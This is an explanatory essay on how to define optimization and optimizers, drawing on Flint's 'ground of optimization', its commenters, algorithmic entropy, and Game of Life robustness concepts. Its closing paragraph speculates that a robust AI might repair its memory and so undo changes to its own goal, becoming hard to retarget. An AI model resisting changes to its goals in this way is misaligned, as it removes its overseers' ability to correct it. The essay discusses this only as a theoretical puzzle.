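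The rock in a box persuaded Flint that a ranking might work after all, if it came with a suitable measure of degree. The measure would have to be zero when every state has the same score, and it would have to handle a score proportional to entropy, which rises in nearly every closed system. Flint observed that this ranking would be extremely flat, since the vast majority of configurations have nearly the same high entropy, an argument that again relies on counting microstates. He hoped that some measure would reflect the flatness, but it couldn't depend on the shape of a peak, because Ngo's traveller has no peak to reach. He asked Ngo whether a suitable measure existed, and left the question open.

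Target sets have a similar weakness, because somebody can choose them after seeing where a system ends up. This problem came up in Flint's exchange with a commenter called ESRogs. Requiring the system to withstand perturbations limits such choices, but a broad enough target can still meet the requirement, as "everything at rest" does for the billiard table. Another commenter argued that the definition depends mostly on whether the target feels like a natural category, which in turn depends on what the observer has seen before.

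Joe Collman raised the converse problem, a case that the size condition wrongly excludes. Suppose an AI's only task is to guard a chess position. The AI starts in the position it is supposed to keep, so its basin is no larger than its target set, and the definition excludes it, as it does a bottle cap. Yet holding a position against a strong opponent can take great skill. Dropping the size condition would admit the AI, but also a rock that stays where it is.

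### Can algorithmic entropy settle the count?

Daniel C's *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (December 2025) starts from the same conflict between optimization and closed systems. Reversible laws of physics send different microstates to different microstates, so a whole closed system can't go from many possible microstates to few. An agent can do this only to a subsystem, and the post describes three ways to do it without violating reversibility. The agent can release heat into the environment. It can store a record of the subsystem's earlier state in its own memory, like Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a door. Or it can use information it already shares with the subsystem. For example, if both hold the same string of bits, the agent can erase the subsystem's copy without losing information, because its own copy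 remains.

To measure entropy, Daniel C uses a theory that Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, develop from earlier work by Péter Gács. They divide phase space into cells and define the entropy of a cell x as

S(x) = K(x) + log π(x),

where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the cell, and π(x) is the cell's volume. A state with all the particles in one place has low entropy because a short program can print the repeated coordinates. Unlike the usual statistical definition, this one doesn't require a probability distribution, so the result doesn't depend on what an observer believes.

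The entropy depends on which computer runs the program, but only within a limit, which is close to what Gleave wanted. Two computers can disagree by no more than the length of a program that translates between them, and a fixed difference in bits is a constant factor in the number of states. Ebtekar and Hutter calculate that even an absurdly long translator of 12 gibibytes would change the entropy by less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin, which is negligible for a large physical system. But that translator is about 100 billion bits long, and an uncertainty of that size would make the measure useless for Gleave's 20 dummy bits. Even a short translator could matter there.

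The choice of cells is a bigger obstacle. If the description is too fine, the usual statistical entropy stays constant, by Liouville's theorem, and the algorithmic version barely rises. Ebtekar and Hutter therefore assume a Markovian coarse-graining, a division into cells in which, once the present cell is known, earlier cells don't help predict the next one. This rule is stricter than choosing whatever macrostates seem natural, but they say that characterizing when a division approximately satisfies it remains an open problem.

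The theory excludes some of the trivial cases. If optimization means lowering a subsystem's entropy, then gas spreading through a sealed box doesn't count, and neither does an isolated metal bar as its temperature evens out, because both gain entropy. Dummy variables that reset without changing anything else are also excluded, because in a closed system the lost information must go somewhere. But clearing a real 64-bit register full of random bits still counts as more optimization than clearing an 8-bit one, since it removes more entropy.

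The original objection arises again with a hot metal bar cooling on a workbench. The bar loses entropy and heats the surrounding air, which is the first of Daniel C's three methods except that no agent is involved. Daniel C begins by dividing the world into an agent, a subsystem and an environment, and gives no way to compare a target set with its basin. To exclude the bar, we would have to explain why nothing in the room counts as the agent, but Flint had hoped to define optimization without identifying an agent.

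## Whether the optimizer can be separated from what it optimizes

Flint did not want to identify an agent first because he thinks many optimizing systems have no separate part that does the optimizing. He argued this in *The ground of optimization*, before anyone objected. He later conceded in the comments that duality (how far a system can be split into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized) is a poor sign that the system contains something like an AI. That concession is about how to spot an AI and doesn't change his original view.

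### The tree and the liver

Flint's main example of a system without a separate optimizer is a tree in a sealed region 100 metres on each side. The tree tends towards its full size even if somebody moves the soil, cuts off a branch or fells the trunk, since a new trunk can sprout from the base. Flint considers whether natural selection or the tree's DNA could be the optimizer. Natural selection explains where the seed came from, but nothing inside the region corresponds to it. The DNA is much like a robot's code in that it stays the same throughout the tree's life and a microscopic change can ruin it. But every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies hardly matters, and DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery and the tree's supply of energy, water and nutrients.

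Flint's argument about DNA doesn't rule out separating a tree from what it optimizes. He says that a robot's code isn't the true engine of optimization either, because it needs the rest of the robot, and he takes the whole robot to be the engine. By the same reasoning, the whole tree could be the engine, and the soil, water and air could be what it optimizes. A better reason to treat the tree differently is that it builds itself. A new leaf is part of the result, but it also captures energy for growing the next leaf, whereas a vase that a robot carries doesn't become part of the robot.

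Flint also says that the tree is not a goal-directed agent. One commenter doubted that this follows from the lack of a separate optimizer. Trees grow branches towards light and roots towards water, and drop their leaves with the seasons, which looks a little like making decisions from a model of the environment. The commenter linked this to Scott Garrabrant's open question of whether anything that behaves like an agent must also have an agent's internal structure.

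Filan points out that some definitions of optimization imply that a person's liver optimizes her income, since she would earn nothing without it. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system whose target is a high bank balance, and that the liver is a necessary part of this system. He thinks there is no answer to whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing. He compares the question to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is a car's true "engine of locomotion". He therefore advises asking only about the whole system.

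Filan replied in the comments that a liver is clearly an optimizer, because it reliably performs various tasks and keeps conditions in the body steady. His question was whether it optimizes its owner's income, and he thinks it doesn't. So he wants a definition that can match a part to its goal, which Flint's cannot do.

Flint's comparisons don't show that such a definition is impossible. A planet and its star both circle their common centre of mass, but for the Earth and the Sun that point is only about 450 kilometres from the Sun's centre, so the Earth does nearly all the orbiting. Which body orbits the other is therefore a matter of degree, as duality is. A car does have an engine, even though the fuel pump isn't it. To work out what a liver optimizes, we could look at what it responds to. If a woman loses her job, she starts looking for another, but her liver carries on as before. If she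 drinks a glass of wine, her liver breaks down the alcohol. This suggests that the liver regulates her blood rather than her bank balance.

### What Flint conceded about duality

Flint wrote that highly dualistic systems may withstand interference with the object they work on but break easily when somebody interferes with the engine. John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, at first liked the idea of using this pattern to identify systems that contain an optimizer, but then thought of a counterexample. A well-built AI should keep working when a server fails or a hard drive corrupts some data, and ideally even when its own source code has minor bugs. Such an AI is hard to break, yet it still seems to be the engine, with the rest of the world as the object it optimizes.

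Flint agreed, and wrote that duality is "not a good measure" for picking out AI-like systems. He wrote that most AI systems of the time were highly dualistic because they relied on computing hardware that the surrounding world mostly left undisturbed, and that this tended to make them brittle. He wanted an AI whose core returns to a stable configuration after damage, and he expected that building one would require thinking about AI differently, without the sharp division between agent and world.

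Flint conceded more than he needed to in response to Wentworth's counterexample. Wentworth's AI is easy to tell apart from the world it acts on, so it has high duality as Flint defines it. It lacks only brittleness, which Flint had described as a possible feature of dualistic systems. A stronger counterexample would be an AI with no clear boundary, like a tree that turns its surroundings into more of itself, but neither Flint nor Wentworth described one.

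### Can we do without the boundary?

Richard Ngo's example of a switch that turns off a powerful AI suggests that applying Flint's definition requires locating the optimizer after all. Pressing a switch takes a fraction of a joule, while lifting a one-kilogram ball one metre up the side of a valley takes about ten. If we measure perturbations by energy, the ball recovers from a much larger perturbation than the one that stops the AI. If we instead call the press large because it disables the AI, every system withstands small perturbations by definition, since any perturbation that stops a system counts as large. The remaining option is Ngo's, which is to treat the switch as special because it controls the part that does the optimizing.

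Flint didn't answer this point, though he told Ngo that he would love to hear more about his alternative definition, which was based on planning. Ngo admitted that his first attempt was loose, but thought it better to be "vaguely right than precisely wrong". A definition based on planning is also close to what Filan wanted, which was a definition that refers to a system's inner workings.

Ngo's version excludes the ball, the black hole and the metal bar, since none of them plans. But it also seems to exclude Flint's square-root program, which only follows the local slope. Filan would object, because he gives gradient ascent, the same method run uphill, as an example of an optimization algorithm. He can tell from the algorithm that each step improves the result a little. So Ngo would probably have to broaden his definition to include gradient descent, as he already expected to do for evolution.

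### Adding a part or changing one

Rohin Shah agreed with Flint that a good definition needn't identify which part of a system does the optimizing, and called this "a feature, not a bug". But he also proposed that a separate object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns that environment into an optimizing system for the task. Under his proposal, a computer program is a goal-directed AI system if adding it to some environment turns that environment into an optimizing system for an "interesting" target set.

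The bottle cap fails this test because capping a bottle doesn't bring back water that has already escaped. The robot passes in a valley with a barrier, where the ball would otherwise get stuck. Taken literally, though, a liver also passes. If a surgeon gives a healthy liver to a dying woman who wants to make money, she and the economy become an optimizing system for her bank balance. The same liver would solve the task of building a house if it were put in a builder, and the task of winning games if it were put in a chess player. Flint had suggested to Ngo that the range of tasks an object can accomplish is a better guide to agency, but a liver does extremely well by that standard too. The test therefore needs to exclude environments that already contain nearly everything the task requires.

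Dovetail's page *Optimizer* proposes testing for an optimizer by changing a part of the system instead of adding one. On its account, as on Flint's, a system can undergo optimization without containing a thing that does it. But if the system's state has distinct regions, we can compare two states that differ in only one region. If only one of those states leads to optimization, this is good evidence that the region where they differ is an optimizer. In the valley with a barrier, swapping a working robot for a broken one leaves the ball stuck, which is good evidence that the working robot is an optimizer.

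The ball also passes this test, since replacing it with a cube prevents the system from reaching its target. The valley passes too, because flattening it has the same effect, and so does a healthy liver when the target is a high bank balance, because replacing it with a failed one prevents the system from reaching that target. The test finds parts that the system needs, but Flint's point about the liver was that being needed doesn't make a part the optimizer.

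Dovetail also admits that someone could construct a system in which changing any one part produces optimization but changing several parts together does not. Suppose an electrician connects a thermostat and heater to two switches so that they work only when exactly one switch is on, like a light with a switch at each end of a staircase. Both switches are off at first. Flipping either one makes the room tend towards the set temperature, but flipping both does nothing. Each switch therefore passes the test, but a region containing both fails it. Dovetail compares this to synergistic information, which several sources provide only in combination.

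Backups cause the opposite problem. If Wentworth's AI runs on two servers but needs only one, breaking either server alone makes no difference, so neither counts as an optimizer. Breaking both stops the AI, but the test gives the right answer only if somebody already knows to treat the two servers as one region.

Another commenter suggested using information theory to find the boundary. A group of atoms would count as an individual to the extent that its present state helps predict its next state, even after accounting for its surroundings. The robot scores high because its own atoms predict its next state far better than the surrounding atoms do. Flint hadn't known of this measure and thought it relevant. But a high score doesn't show that something optimizes, because a rock's present state also predicts its next state well.

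### Drawing the boundary by hand

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, by Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, simply supplies a boundary. In the Game of Life, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours. Krakovna and Kumar build their definitions from three objects:

- A pattern is a complete state of the infinite grid, which specifies whether each cell is alive or dead. The agent is a pattern with finitely many live cells.
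- A context is also a pattern, and represents the agent's surroundings.
- A mask marks the cells where the agent replaces whatever the context contained. By default it covers the agent's live cells and a border one cell wide.

To put an agent p into a context c, we copy p's cells wherever the mask applies and c's cells everywhere else, which gives the starting state c(p). Given a set of target states P and a set of contexts C, p is robust for P within C if, for every c in C, the grid starting from c(p) eventually reaches a state in P. A pattern looks more like an optimizing system as C gets larger and P gets smaller, although Krakovna and Kumar don't settle how to measure either size. The mask is used only to build the starting state. A pattern can later move or merge with its surroundings, and the definitions don't include a way to find it again.

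For the eater, which swallows gliders, C contains boards where gliders travel towards it, and P contains only the board with the eater alone. C is narrower than this suggests, because the eater can handle only gliders on a particular diagonal. An early version of the post allowed any spaceship, meaning any pattern that travels, until a commenter pointed this out. Another commenter noted that a pattern called Eater 2 can handle gliders on four adjacent lanes, but that most patterns disintegrate if anything in them is changed.

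The glider is the paper's analogue of the satellite, because a collision can redirect it and it doesn't return to its old path. It meets the formal definition in a weak sense, since on an otherwise empty board it always regains its shape after four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. But C then contains only one context, so the glider hasn't withstood any disturbance.

Krakovna and Kumar originally also counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because one or two live cells added to it have too few neighbours to survive and die after one step. They then realized that the same argument applies to every finite pattern, since stray cells in an empty part of the board die without affecting the pattern. They corrected the post, remarking that a criterion every finite pattern meets is not very interesting.

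The correction matters most for the block, a two-by-two square of live cells that is their analogue of the bottle cap. In a 100-by-100 area around a block, there are 9,968 places far enough away for a single stray cell to die without disturbing it. Including the board with no stray cell, 9,969 starting states lead to the same final state. By the measure Flint suggested to Ngo, the size of the target set relative to the basin, the block is a powerful optimizer, although it does nothing. Specifying the block's location with the mask doesn't change this result, because robustness depends only on whether the board reaches the target, not on whether the agent contributed.

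One commenter accepted that every finite pattern is an optimizing system, and proposed analysing causally independent parts separately. Suppose that two planets 20 light-years from Earth will collide in less than 20 years. Whatever people do on Earth, the universe tends towards a state in which the planets have collided, so the universe as a whole is an optimizing system. But nothing on Earth can affect the planets before they collide, so we can treat the Earth and the planets as two systems. In the same way, we can separate the block from the empty patch where the stray cell dies.

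This removes the block's undeserved credit. But the empty patch and the colliding planets still count as optimizing systems, and they are as trivial as the ball in the valley. Causal independence also can't separate a robot from the ball it carries, because the robot has to affect the ball to optimize anything.

Control theory provides another trivial case, in which the system is already divided into a controller and an environment. *Seven ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* (2025), by Alfred Harwood, examines a theorem which implies that, under certain conditions, the controller contains a model of the environment. Harwood retells a counterexample by Imran Thobani, in which high and low waves alternate every hour on a beach. The first wave either throws a radioactive rock far up the beach or drags it to the seabed, and no later wave moves it. An observer could work out what the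 waves are doing now from the rock's location, which shows which kind of wave came first, and its radioactivity, which shows how many hours have passed. The rock therefore qualifies as a controller that models the waves, although it controls nothing.

Harwood suggests requiring that the controller act on its environment, and that changes in the environment alter the controller's model. The rock would fail this test because it has no effect on the waves. But mutual influence alone wouldn't exclude a black hole, which pulls in gas and grows heavier as the gas arrives.

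### Does retargetability separate the robot from the ball?

Retargetability (whether a tiny change can give a system a new target and leave it just as robust) looks more promising, because we can test for it without first locating an optimizer. Flint counts the robot as retargetable but not the ball. The black hole isn't retargetable either, since no tiny change will make the gas gather somewhere else. Flint places the tree in between, because somebody would have to change the genetic code in all of its cells at once to make it grow leaves of a different shape.

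Some very simple systems still meet the criterion. A small turn of the dial gives a thermostat a new target temperature and leaves it just as robust. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* includes a glider gun, a pattern that keeps firing gliders. If the goal is to have a glider in a particular quarter of the board, rotating the gun is enough to switch between the four possible goals.

Rotating the gun alters many cells, so it is a small change only if we measure a change by the length of its description. By that measure the ball is retargetable too, because "replace the valley with its mirror image" is a short description, even though carrying it out would mean moving a lot of rock. If we count altered atoms or cells instead, the ball is not retargetable, as Flint intended, but the gun is less clearly retargetable too.

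The robot and the ball also differ less in kind than Flint's examples suggest. He treats the robot's memory as part of the system's configuration, so changing the robot's goal means moving the system from one basin of attraction to another. Pushing a ball over a ridge into the next valley does the same, and a microscopic push is enough if the ball is already at the top. The two still differ in degree, because only a few of the ball's positions are that close to another basin, whereas changing a few memory cells can move the robot into another basin wherever it stands.

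Krakovna and Kumar suspect that retargetability conflicts with robustness. If a small change can give a system a new goal, its surroundings may make that change by accident. Their example is a Game of Life pattern that works as a general-purpose computer. Changing its input gives it a new target, so it isn't robust in any context that interferes with the input. Conversely, if Wentworth's robust AI repairs corrupted memory, it may also undo a change to its own goal, which would make it less retargetable than an ordinary robot. Using retargetability to exclude the ball would then risk excluding an AI that was very good at protecting its goals.
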